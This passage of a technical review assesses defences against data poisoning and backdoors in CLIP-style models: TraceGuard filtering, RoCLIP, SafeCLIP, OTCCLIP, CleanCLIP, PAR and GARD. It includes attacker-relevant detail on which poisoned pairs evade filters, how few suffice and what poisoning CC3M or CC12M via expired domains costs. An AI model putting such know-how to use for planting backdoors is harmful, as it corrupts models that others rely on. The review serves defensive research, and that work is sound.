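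This last step often matters more than the amount removed. For BadCLIP++, the provisional set contained 58% of the poisoned pairs and the final set contained all of them. TraceGuard removed 5% of that dataset and left an ASR of 3.20%, whereas deleting the top 5% of a ranking left an ASR of 84.60%.

### What TraceGuard caught and missed

Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of the configurations, the attack's success measure was at most 1% after training on the remaining data. Deleting the same number of pairs at random had almost no effect. Against BadCLIP, random deletion left an average attack success rate of 57.51%, compared with 0.06% for TraceGuard.

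These averages cover much more than CLIP training. Only five of the 19 attacks used CC3M, in a sample of about 100,000 pairs, and nine were on models that generate text about images. One attack hardly worked even without a defence. The largest dataset in the runtime tests had about 592,000 examples and took between three and four hours to process, so there is no evidence yet about how TraceGuard performs on datasets the size of CC12M or RedCaps.

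The attack of Yao and colleagues, which alters only captions, shows how a filter can catch most of the poison and still fail. TraceGuard removed 91.33% of the poisoned pairs, but the attack worked as well as before. Li and colleagues then trained models on differently filtered versions of the same data, once each:

| Pairs removed | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.16 |
| All the poisoned pairs | 1.55 |
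| Only the poisoned pairs that TraceGuard caught | 78.98 |
| Everything TraceGuard selected | 91.72 |
| Random clean pairs, as many as TraceGuard removed in total | 94.42 |

The reported percentages fit a total of 900 poisoned pairs, so TraceGuard missed about 78, and those 78 worked almost as well as all 900. This is plausible if the attacker used many more pairs than necessary. Yao and colleagues found that one version of their attack stopped improving at 35 poisoned pairs per chosen image.

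The higher ASR after removing clean pairs might mean that clean data helps suppress the attack. But another undefended model in the same paper had an ASR of 93.1%, so the increase could equally be due to variation between training runs.

TraceGuard's other clear failure was on BadCLIP++, which it could not find at the tested poisoning rates below 5%, even though it removed 10% of the data each time. A 5% rate would mean about 166,000 poisoned pairs in CC3M. If these failures are more typical than its success in the main experiment, TraceGuard would miss every realistic attack.

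The results also depend on the choice of encoder and the mix of attacks in the dataset. With ready-made encoders, TraceGuard caught all the BadCLIP++ pairs when it used CLIP's ResNet-50, but only 1% when it used ViT-B/16. When Li and colleagues put 300 BadCLIP++ pairs and 300 patch-attack pairs into one dataset, TraceGuard caught all the BadCLIP++ pairs but missed 286 of the others. It removes a single set of pairs, so finding one attack can cause it to miss another.

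### Missed pairs in larger datasets

A percentage can hide how much poison remains. If a filter catches a share R of the poisoned pairs in a dataset of N pairs with poisoning rate r, the number it misses is N × r × (1 − R). At a rate of 0.01%, this gives:

| Dataset | Poisoned pairs | Missed at 95% recall | Missed at 98.4% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 332 | 17 | 5 |
| CC12M | 1,242 | 62 | 20 |
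| LAION-400M | 40,800 | 2,040 | 650 |

The experiments of Carlini and Terzis suggest that a few hundred poisoned pairs have much the same effect in datasets of quite different sizes, so the number of poisoned pairs left after filtering matters as well as their share. If the same share of each dataset were poisoned, a filter with 95% recall might protect CC3M but leave too many poisoned pairs in LAION-400M.

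The table assumes that the attacker poisons the same share of every dataset. An attacker who instead poisoned 300 pairs in either CC3M or LAION-400M would have 15 left after filtering at 95% recall. The larger dataset is more exposed mainly because an attacker can poison more pairs in it. To have 300 pairs left, the attacker would need to poison 6,000, which is 0.18% of CC3M but only 0.05% of CC12M. By the earlier estimates for expired domains, $1,000 would buy control of about 2,700 images in CC3M and 15,000 in CC12M. At that budget, the same filter could therefore make an attack unaffordable on CC3M but not on CC12M.

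This calculation uses a fixed recall, although recall can change with the number of poisoned pairs. Poison may be easier to find when there is more of it, as it was for TraceGuard with BadCLIP++. But the calculation is still a good reason for defenders of large datasets to consider how many poisoned pairs a filter might miss, as well as the percentage it catches.

### Filtering data that nobody has poisoned

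Most datasets are probably not poisoned, so a defender should also know what a filter does to clean data. Deleting the top 10% of a ranking removes 10% of the data even if none of it is poisoned. TraceGuard can vary the amount, but it always removes at least 1%, the smallest share, which it falls back on when no share has enough contrast. Even in a clean dataset, some pairs will also be in the top 10% of several rankings.

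Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard on clean examples from CC3M and from the training and validation sets of COCO. They also built a mixture with equal numbers of examples from these three sources and CIRR, a dataset for searches that combine a picture with text. The table shows the percentage of clean examples that TraceGuard removed.

| Source | On its own | Within the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 5.00 | 41.42 |
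| COCO training set | 10.00 | 7.07 |
| COCO validation set | 5.01 | 5.73 |
| CIRR | – | 25.77 |
| Whole mixture | – | 20.00 |

The change is most striking for CC3M. TraceGuard removed 5% of its pairs when CC3M was filtered alone, but 40% when it was combined with data from cleaner sources. The pairs were the same, but TraceGuard measures how unusual a pair is within its dataset, and alt text looks unusual beside COCO's uniform descriptions.

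A filter applied to a training set that combines CC3M, CC12M and RedCaps might remove a large part of whichever source differs most from the others. Filtering each source separately before combining them would avoid this, though it might make an attack spread across all three harder to detect.

Agreement between the measures is not a reliable sign of poison. In clean CC3M, TraceGuard removed 43.46% of the pairs that were in the top 10% on at least three of its six measures. In the COCO training set, it removed 12.09% of such pairs and 9.90% of those that weren't in the top 10% on any measure. The COCO removals are close to random, which is hard to reconcile with how the method is supposed to work.

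A defender can't tell whether a dataset is poisoned from how much data a defence removes. TraceGuard removed 5% of the CC3M sample when it contained BadCLIP++ poison and 5% of CC3M when it contained no poison.

### Who loses when unusual data go

A filter that deletes unusual pairs will also delete rare but genuine ones, and these aren't spread evenly across subjects or people. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Who's in and who's out?*, looking at the similarity filter that curators use to improve web data. They took 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a large web collection, and kept the 30% whose images and captions matched best, as measured by OpenAI's CLIP.

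The filter was more likely to discard captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" than those with other identity terms. It kept 48% of English captions, a higher share than for any other common language, and it favoured websites from Western countries. In a sample of images with a single face, software labelled 42.1% more faces as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards.

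Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because groups already less common in the data lost a larger share of their images. They acknowledge that software guessed people's gender and age from their faces, often unreliably, and that words in a caption are a rough guide to who is in the picture. Some groups' images may also come from websites with worse captions, in which case the filter would be removing them because of the captions rather than the people shown.

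That filter discards 70% of the data, far more than a defence against poisoning needs to. But detectors that compare images with captions, such as plain similarity filtering, rely on the same kind of model and may well have the same biases. Nobody seems to have audited the isolation scores in a similar way.

Clean images of rare subjects may also be a problem. The word "mangosteen" occurs 212 times in CC12M, so a random batch of 2,048 pairs contains a mangosteen caption only about once in 30 batches. A photo of a mangosteen will hardly ever have another one nearby, just like a patched image at a low poisoning rate. It will look ordinary if the model places it close to other fruit, but otherwise DAO may rank it with the poison.

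ImageNet accuracy wouldn't reveal the loss of subjects outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and coverage of such subjects is one of the main reasons to use CC12M. Before deleting anything, a defender could compare how much a filter would remove from each source, language and subject, which takes very little computation. If the filter singles out a small group of pairs that share a phrase or website, someone can also inspect them and judge whether they are images of rare fruit, broken links or an attack.

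## Training methods and repairs that tolerate poisoned data

Filters protect a model by deleting image-caption pairs, which may include the dataset's only photos of a rare fruit. Other defences keep all the data and either reduce the influence of poisoned pairs during training or repair the model afterwards.

### Giving images new captions

RoCLIP, a training method that Yang and colleagues published in 2023, is meant to separate poisoned images from their captions. In every third epoch, it replaces each image's caption with the one closest to the image in a large random pool. A patched photo of a dog with a caption about bananas will probably get a caption about a dog. The model trains on these pairs with the usual CLIP loss. The pool contains 2% as many captions as the dataset, and captions from each new batch replace the oldest ones.

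In the other epochs, the model trains on the original pairs, including the poisoned ones. Throughout training, RoCLIP also crops, flips, recolours and blurs the images at random, and swaps or deletes words in the captions.

Re-matching helps only until the model learns the trigger. Once the model embeds patched photos near captions about bananas, the closest caption in the pool will also be about bananas, and re-matching will strengthen the backdoor. Yang and colleagues therefore rely on the model learning poisoned pairs more slowly than clean ones early in training.

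On a million pairs from CC3M, RoCLIP lowered the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 12.5% and of the patch backdoor from 78% to zero. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.6%, but linear-probe accuracy rose from 22.2% to 24.1%.

Much of RoCLIP's protection may come from altering the images and captions. In a test on 100,000 pairs, the alterations alone reduced the patch's attack success rate (ASR) from 42.3% to 0.33%, while re-matching alone reduced it to 0.67%. Re-matching also doesn't easily explain why RoCLIP stopped the clean-label attack in the same sample, since the best caption for a patched photo of a banana is still about bananas. Re-matching was more useful against targeted poisoning, where the ASR was zero with re-matching alone and 12.5% with the alterations alone.

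SafeCLIP, from the same research group, is more selective about which pairs it uses to connect images with text. It sorts the pairs into safe and risky ones and applies the CLIP loss only to the safe ones. For the risky pairs, it trains the image encoder only on the images and the text encoder only on the captions, so neither learns to associate a patch with bananas. The safe set grows as training continues.

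The disadvantage of SafeCLIP is that the model initially learns few connections between images and text. When 0.5% of the data is poisoned, SafeCLIP puts more than 70% of the clean pairs in the risky group, according to *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025).

### Matching parts of an image with words

Zhang and colleagues' own method, OTCCLIP, also gives images new captions but chooses them differently. RoCLIP compares one embedding for the whole image with one for the whole caption, which can hide a small mismatch. OTCCLIP compares regions of the image with individual words, using optimal transport, a way to find the cheapest plan for moving quantities from one set of places to another. The cost of matching an image with a caption is

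$$
M = \min_{T}\sum_{u,v} T_{uv}\,(1-s_{uv})
$$

where $s_{uv}$ is the similarity between region u and word v, and $T_{uv}$ is the weight moved from that region to that word. Every region must send out all its weight, and every word must receive its full share.

Suppose an image has two regions, a dog and a beach, each with a weight of 0.5, and the main words in a caption are "dog" and "sand". If the dog region has a similarity of 0.8 to "dog" and the beach region has 0.7 to "sand", and distance is one minus similarity, this matching has a total distance of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. For a caption about bananas on a stall, all the similarities might be 0.1, so every matching would have a total distance of 0.9.

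OTCCLIP gives each image the caption with the smallest matching distance from a pool of 10,000. It then trains on the new pairs with the CLIP loss and a term that further reduces that distance. Every second epoch, it adds a similar term within each image and each caption. OTCCLIP approximates the distance to save time, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is still slower than comparing whole embeddings and could become a problem for very large datasets.

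### Results from three groups

Three groups have tested RoCLIP on CC3M or samples of it, and two of them also tested SafeCLIP. The table shows the ASR in per cent.

| Attack | Source | Pairs | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Yang and colleagues | 1 million | 78 | 0 | – |
| Patch | Zhang and colleagues | 1 million | 93.25 | 11.72 | 0 |
| Patch | Huang and colleagues | 2.3 million | 100 | About 0 | About 0 |
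| Blended picture | Yang and colleagues | 100,000 | 28 | 0.33 | – |
| Blended picture | Zhang and colleagues | 1 million | 99.30 | 23.71 | 5.47 |
| Blended picture | Huang and colleagues | 2.3 million | 75.9 | 51.4 | 53.6 |
| Targeted poisoning | Yang and colleagues | 1 million | 93.75 | 12.50 | – |
| Targeted poisoning | Zhang and colleagues | 1 million | 93.75 | 56.25 | 6.25 |
| Targeted poisoning | Huang and colleagues | 2.3 million | 100 | 100 | 100 |

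Both methods work well against the patch, but they work less well against the blended picture as the dataset grows. RoCLIP's schedule may be part of the reason. The model trains for two ordinary epochs before the first re-matching, and a larger dataset gives it more steps in those epochs to learn the trigger. Re-matching after a fixed number of steps would test this. But the groups also used different poisoning rates and training settings, so dataset size may not be the cause.

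The 100% success rate for targeted poisoning is weaker evidence than it looks, because it appears to reflect a single attack against each defence. Huang and colleagues' poisoned images were all copies of one picture. Zhang and colleagues' results are probably more informative if they used 16 images, as Yang and colleagues did. The 56.25% under RoCLIP would then be nine successes, and the 6.25% under SafeCLIP would be one.

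Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods on COCO and Visual Genome. The next table again gives the ASR in per cent.

| Attack | Dataset | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended picture | CC3M sample | 99.30 | 23.71 | 5.47 | 0.30 |
| Blended picture | COCO | 92.50 | 43.60 | 36.67 | 0 |
| Blended picture | Visual Genome | 86.97 | 19.60 | 6.33 | 0 |
| Targeted poisoning | CC3M sample | 93.75 | 56.25 | 6.25 | 0 |
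| Targeted poisoning | COCO | 68.75 | 43.75 | 25.00 | 6.25 |
| Targeted poisoning | Visual Genome | 75.00 | 37.50 | 6.25 | 0 |

OTCCLIP used the same settings on all three datasets, so the experiment tests whether the settings carry over as well as whether the method does. The result is promising, but the backdoor poisoning rate was 5% on COCO and Visual Genome and 0.5% on the CC3M sample. SafeCLIP's worse results on COCO could therefore come from the higher poisoning rate, the captions or the smaller dataset.

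The claim that OTCCLIP also improves accuracy has a weaker basis. Zhang and colleagues report 10.50% accuracy on ImageNet for OTCCLIP, against 9.6% for ordinary CLIP and 6.63% for RoCLIP. But their accuracy figures for CLIP and RoCLIP on ten test datasets exactly match those Yang and colleagues reported earlier. Zhang and colleagues probably copied these figures, so the models they compare may have been trained under different conditions.

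Zhang and colleagues did not test CC12M or RedCaps. RedCaps should be difficult for both re-matching methods, because a pool of jokes and remarks may contain few captions that describe a given photo. Poisoned photos would still lose their banana captions, but clean photos would often end up with worse captions than they started with.

### Poisoned captions on CC3M and YFCC15M

Yao and colleagues also tested their caption-only attack on 24 chosen images against RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, which allows a comparison between web pages and Flickr.

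| Defence | ASR on CC3M sample (%) | ASR on YFCC15M sample (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.83 | 91.67 |
| RoCLIP | 70.83 | 75.00 |
| SafeCLIP | 64.17 | 54.17 |

Neither method gave adequate protection on either dataset. Under RoCLIP, the attack succeeded on 17 images for CC3M and 18 for YFCC15M, so the choice of dataset made almost no difference. SafeCLIP seems to have worked slightly better on YFCC15M, but the reported 64.17% isn't a whole number of images out of 24, so it may be a misprint or an average over several runs.

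Yao and colleagues report that CleanCLIP, which repairs models after training, also failed to stop their attacks. The good results of RoCLIP and SafeCLIP against the patch therefore don't carry over to these attacks, even on the same kind of data.

### Repairing a finished model

Repairing a finished model is much cheaper than training a new one. CleanCLIP, the method of Bansal and colleagues, continues training on about 100,000 clean pairs with the loss

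$$
\mathcal{L} = a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}
$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the usual loss for matching images with captions. The self-supervised loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$ brings each image closer to an altered copy of itself and pushes it away from copies of other images. It does the same for captions. The weights a and b are normally both 1.

In models trained on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs, CleanCLIP reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of the patch trigger from 99.94% to 10.46% and of the warping trigger from 99.17% to 0.1%. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. CleanCLIP combines the usual loss with a self-supervised loss, and both are necessary. The patch still worked 99.8% of the time with the usual loss alone. Using only the self-supervised loss reduced the patch's ASR to 0.9%, but clean accuracy fell from 19.06%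 to 13.05%.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, argue that CleanCLIP works mainly when its alterations resemble the trigger. On a model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, CleanCLIP left an attack success rate (ASR) of 14.5% when the trigger was a patch of random noise and 62.3% when it was a patch of coloured stripes. Adding stripes to the alterations nearly eliminated a backdoor triggered by stripes blended over the whole image, but only reduced the ASR from 42.4% to 34.6% when the trigger was overlaid text. Defenders don't know the trigger, so they can't choose alterations to match it.

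Singh and colleagues' own method, PAR, pushes the model away from its poisoned state without altering the images much:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(S_x\,[S_x \le \tau] + S_t\,[S_t \le \tau]\right)
$$

$S_x$ is the average squared distance between the images' new embeddings and those from the poisoned model, and $S_t$ is the same for captions. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the push stops once the distance exceeds the threshold τ (not the temperature). Since the embeddings have length 1, $S_x$ equals 2 minus twice the average similarity. The chosen threshold of 2.15 corresponds to a similarity of −0.075, so the new embeddings are on average slightly more than 90° from the old ones.

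The model can still match images with captions because both encoders move, but this doesn't guarantee that the backdoor disappears. Reversing the sign of every embedding would raise $S_x$ to its maximum of 4 and leave every similarity between an image and a caption unchanged, including those between images with the patch and captions about bananas. In practice PAR usually weakens the backdoor. It left an ASR of 6.3% for the random patch, 42.4% for the striped patch and 0.1% for the blended stripes, where CleanCLIP left 61.8%. Clean accuracy fell from roughly 57.5% to about 53% after either repair.

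### Searching for weak points

InverTune, as Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe it in *GARD*, looks for a single small change that disturbs the model on many images. It uses the model's responses to guess the attacker's target, reconstructs a likely trigger and then trains the model to stop responding to that trigger. If the guessed target is wrong, the repair goes wrong too. Wang and colleagues found this happened when the trigger was spread over the whole image.

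GARD, Wang and colleagues' own method, doesn't try to identify the target or trigger. It repeats three steps:

1. Change a clean image slightly all over, in whatever way moves its embedding furthest.
2. Replace a small square of the image with a patch chosen in the same way.
3. Train the image encoder to give both altered versions nearly the same embedding as the original, while still matching clean images with their captions.

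The third step minimises

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{GARD}} = \lambda_{\text{cm}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_g(1-\mathrm{sim}_g) + \lambda_p(1-\mathrm{sim}_p)
$$

where sim_g and sim_p are the average similarities between the original images and the versions altered all over or with a patch, and the λs are weights.

An experiment with 256 images supports using both whole-image changes and patches. BadVision is an attack that spreads its trigger over the whole image. In a model backdoored with BadVision, changing the whole image raised the probability of the attacker's target by 30.61 percentage points, while adding a patch raised it by 0.03. In a model backdoored with BadCLIP, whose trigger is a small patch, the whole-image change raised it by 0.11 points and the patch by 3.43. The test patch differed from the real trigger in size and position, so GARD needn't reproduce the trigger exactly.

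Wang and colleagues tested six attacks on two image encoders, and the repair method GARD reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in all 12 cases. None of the other repairs, including CleanCLIP, PAR and InverTune, did so every time.

### How the original training affects repair

Whether CleanCLIP works may depend on how the model was trained before the repair. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) trained models on CC3M and on CC6M, a set of 6 million pairs from CC12M. They poisoned 0.05% of each dataset (1,500 pairs in CC3M and 3,000 in CC6M). They trained some models with only the usual CLIP loss and others with the self-supervised loss that CleanCLIP also uses added to it. All had an ASR above 99%.

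Verma and colleagues then repaired each model with 100,000 clean pairs, trying at least eight learning rates. The table shows the best clean accuracy among the repaired models with an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 5%.

| Original data | Original loss | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | CLIP | 16.00 | 16.49 | +3% |
| CC6M | CLIP | 23.76 | 24.04 | +1% |
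| CC3M | CLIP and self-supervised | 17.04 | 14.16 | −17% |
| CC6M | CLIP and self-supervised | 23.86 | 13.05 | −45% |

With the usual loss, CleanCLIP worked equally well on both datasets. With the self-supervised loss, the repair had significant drawbacks on CC3M and was much worse on CC6M. The larger dataset also had twice as many poisoned pairs, and the repair data was a smaller share of it, so size alone may not explain the difference. The models with the self-supervised loss also trained in batches of 128 instead of 256. Repeating the experiment with equal batch sizes would show how much of the effect comes from the loss.

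These results are best cases, because Verma and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point using the ASR, which a defender can't measure. For models trained with the usual loss on CC6M, this hardly matters, since longer repair led to a low ASR and good accuracy. But with the self-supervised loss, the best model appeared partway through the repair, and further training could lower accuracy while raising the ASR again.

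Adding self-supervised objectives helped Huang and colleagues stop the attacks that remained after filtering, but if some poison survives such training, CleanCLIP may have more trouble removing its effects. A defender who plans to use both should test them together.

Repair can work better when the original dataset is larger, if the number of poisoned pairs stays the same. Bansal and colleagues kept that number at 1,500 and found that the attack success rate after CleanCLIP was 24.66% with 500,000 training pairs, 10.91% with 1.5 million and 7.7% with 3 million. They attribute the improvement to the falling poisoning rate. The models with more data had also learned more from clean examples, which may have made them easier to repair.

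### The source of the repair data

Most tests of CleanCLIP and PAR use clean pairs from CC3M, which is convenient when the poisoned pairs also came from CC3M. Bansal and colleagues also tried repairing models trained on poisoned CC3M with 100,000 pairs from each of two other sources, COCO and SBU Captions (Flickr photos with their users' captions).

| Measure | CC3M repair (%) | COCO repair (%) | SBU repair (%) |
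|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, patch | 10.46 | 29.31 | 2.50 |
| ASR, blended picture | 9.80 | 0 | 19.74 |
| ASR, warping | 0.10 | 3.79 | 5.40 |
| ASR, clean-label | 11.08 | 5.96 | 0.04 |
| Average clean accuracy | 18.5 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

Every source removed most of the backdoors, though none was best against all four. COCO and SBU gave lower clean accuracy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest this may be because the two datasets differ from CC3M. But the repairs with COCO and SBU also used a learning rate 50 times higher and gave the self-supervised loss eight times the weight. Repairing with CC3M at the same settings would show whether the source matters.

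Singh and colleagues tested PAR with synthetic pairs, in which a program generates an image for each caption. They used a vision transformer as the image encoder and the same settings for both sources.

| Trigger | Repair pairs | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped patch | 250,000 from CC3M | 54.4 | 50.1 |
| Striped patch | 250,000 synthetic | 50.0 | 15.9 |
| Striped patch | 500,000 synthetic | 48.0 | 3.7 |
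| Overlaid text | 250,000 from CC3M | 56.1 | 37.3 |
| Overlaid text | 250,000 synthetic | 49.5 | 5.9 |
| Overlaid text | 500,000 synthetic | 49.3 | 5.2 |

Synthetic data removed much more of both backdoors but lowered accuracy on ImageNet. A fairer comparison would adjust the threshold until both sources gave the same accuracy. When Singh and colleagues varied the threshold for a ResNet-50, the two sources gave similar trade-offs, with slightly lower accuracy for synthetic data. The loss of accuracy also depends on the test. After repair with 250,000 synthetic pairs, the models found the right captions for COCO photos at least as well as after repair with CC3M, perhaps because the synthetic pairs have better captions.

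Wang and colleagues also used different repair data for each method in their comparison, with 500,000 CC3M pairs for CleanCLIP and PAR, but 20,000 ImageNet examples for GARD and 50,000 for InverTune. They then measured accuracy and ASR on ImageNet, which may have favoured GARD and InverTune. Bansal and colleagues had already found that training the image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet images reduced the ASR of all four of their attacks to at most 0.17%. Some of GARD's success may therefore come from the ImageNet data and not from its search for weak points. Giving every method the same 20,000 examples would test this.

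The repair data must also be very clean. When Verma and colleagues put five poisoned pairs among the 100,000 repair pairs, CleanCLIP could preserve the accuracy of models trained with the usual loss, but their ASR stayed at 30% to 50%. With the self-supervised loss, no repaired CC3M model had an ASR below 90%.

If someone has poisoned 0.01% of CC3M, a random sample of 100,000 pairs will contain about ten poisoned ones, twice as many as in that test. A defender therefore can't safely repair the model with a random part of the suspect dataset. Selecting only the least suspicious pairs would help, because a repair needs only 3% of CC3M, so the defender can discard many clean pairs. Synthetic data also avoids the problem, unless someone has poisoned the image generator too. PAR may be less sensitive to poison in the repair data than CleanCLIP, since Singh and colleagues report that it still works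 with a small amount.

### Models trained on 400 million pairs

Many repair experiments start with OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs. Researchers train it further on a small poisoned dataset, because training such a model from scratch would be too expensive. Singh and colleagues did this in nearly all their tests, using 400,000 CC3M pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned. Bansal and colleagues did it once, using 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and Verma and colleagues did it with CC6M. Wang and colleagues also used OpenAI's models for all 12 of their main tests.

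These experiments are realistic if an attacker downloads a public model, adds a backdoor and republishes it, or if a company fine-tunes a model on poisoned data. They are much less informative about poison in the original 400 million pairs. Singh and colleagues poisoned 2,000 pairs, or one in every 200, and trained the model on this dataset for only five epochs after it had learned about ordinary images. In the original dataset, 2,000 pairs would make up 0.0005% of the total, and the model would learn from them alongside everything else.

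It isn't clear which kind of backdoor is harder to remove. In Verma and colleagues' tests with the usual loss, the fine-tuned OpenAI model lost 17% of its original accuracy when its ASR was brought down to 5%, while the model trained from scratch on CC6M lost no accuracy. Singh and colleagues also used PAR to repair one model trained from scratch on a million CC3M pairs, which reduced its ASR from 91.3% to zero and slightly improved its accuracy. But that model's accuracy was only 5.9% before the repair, so the result is weak evidence of how well PAR would work on a strong model trained from scratch.

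The experiments with OpenAI's models also can't show whether RoCLIP, SafeCLIP or OTCCLIP would protect a large training run, because these methods have to work during initial training. Singh and colleagues tried adapting SafeCLIP to an already poisoned model, but the attack still succeeded 41% of the time and accuracy fell to 39%. The largest dataset used to test the three methods in training from scratch was CC3M, which is less than 1% of the size of OpenAI's.

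A better test of both kinds of defence would be to train a model on all of CC12M with a few hundred poisoned pairs, then repair it with clean pairs from CC12M, RedCaps and a synthetic dataset. This would show whether a backdoor learned from the start of training is harder to remove and whether the source of the repair data matters, though the training run would still be far smaller than OpenAI's.
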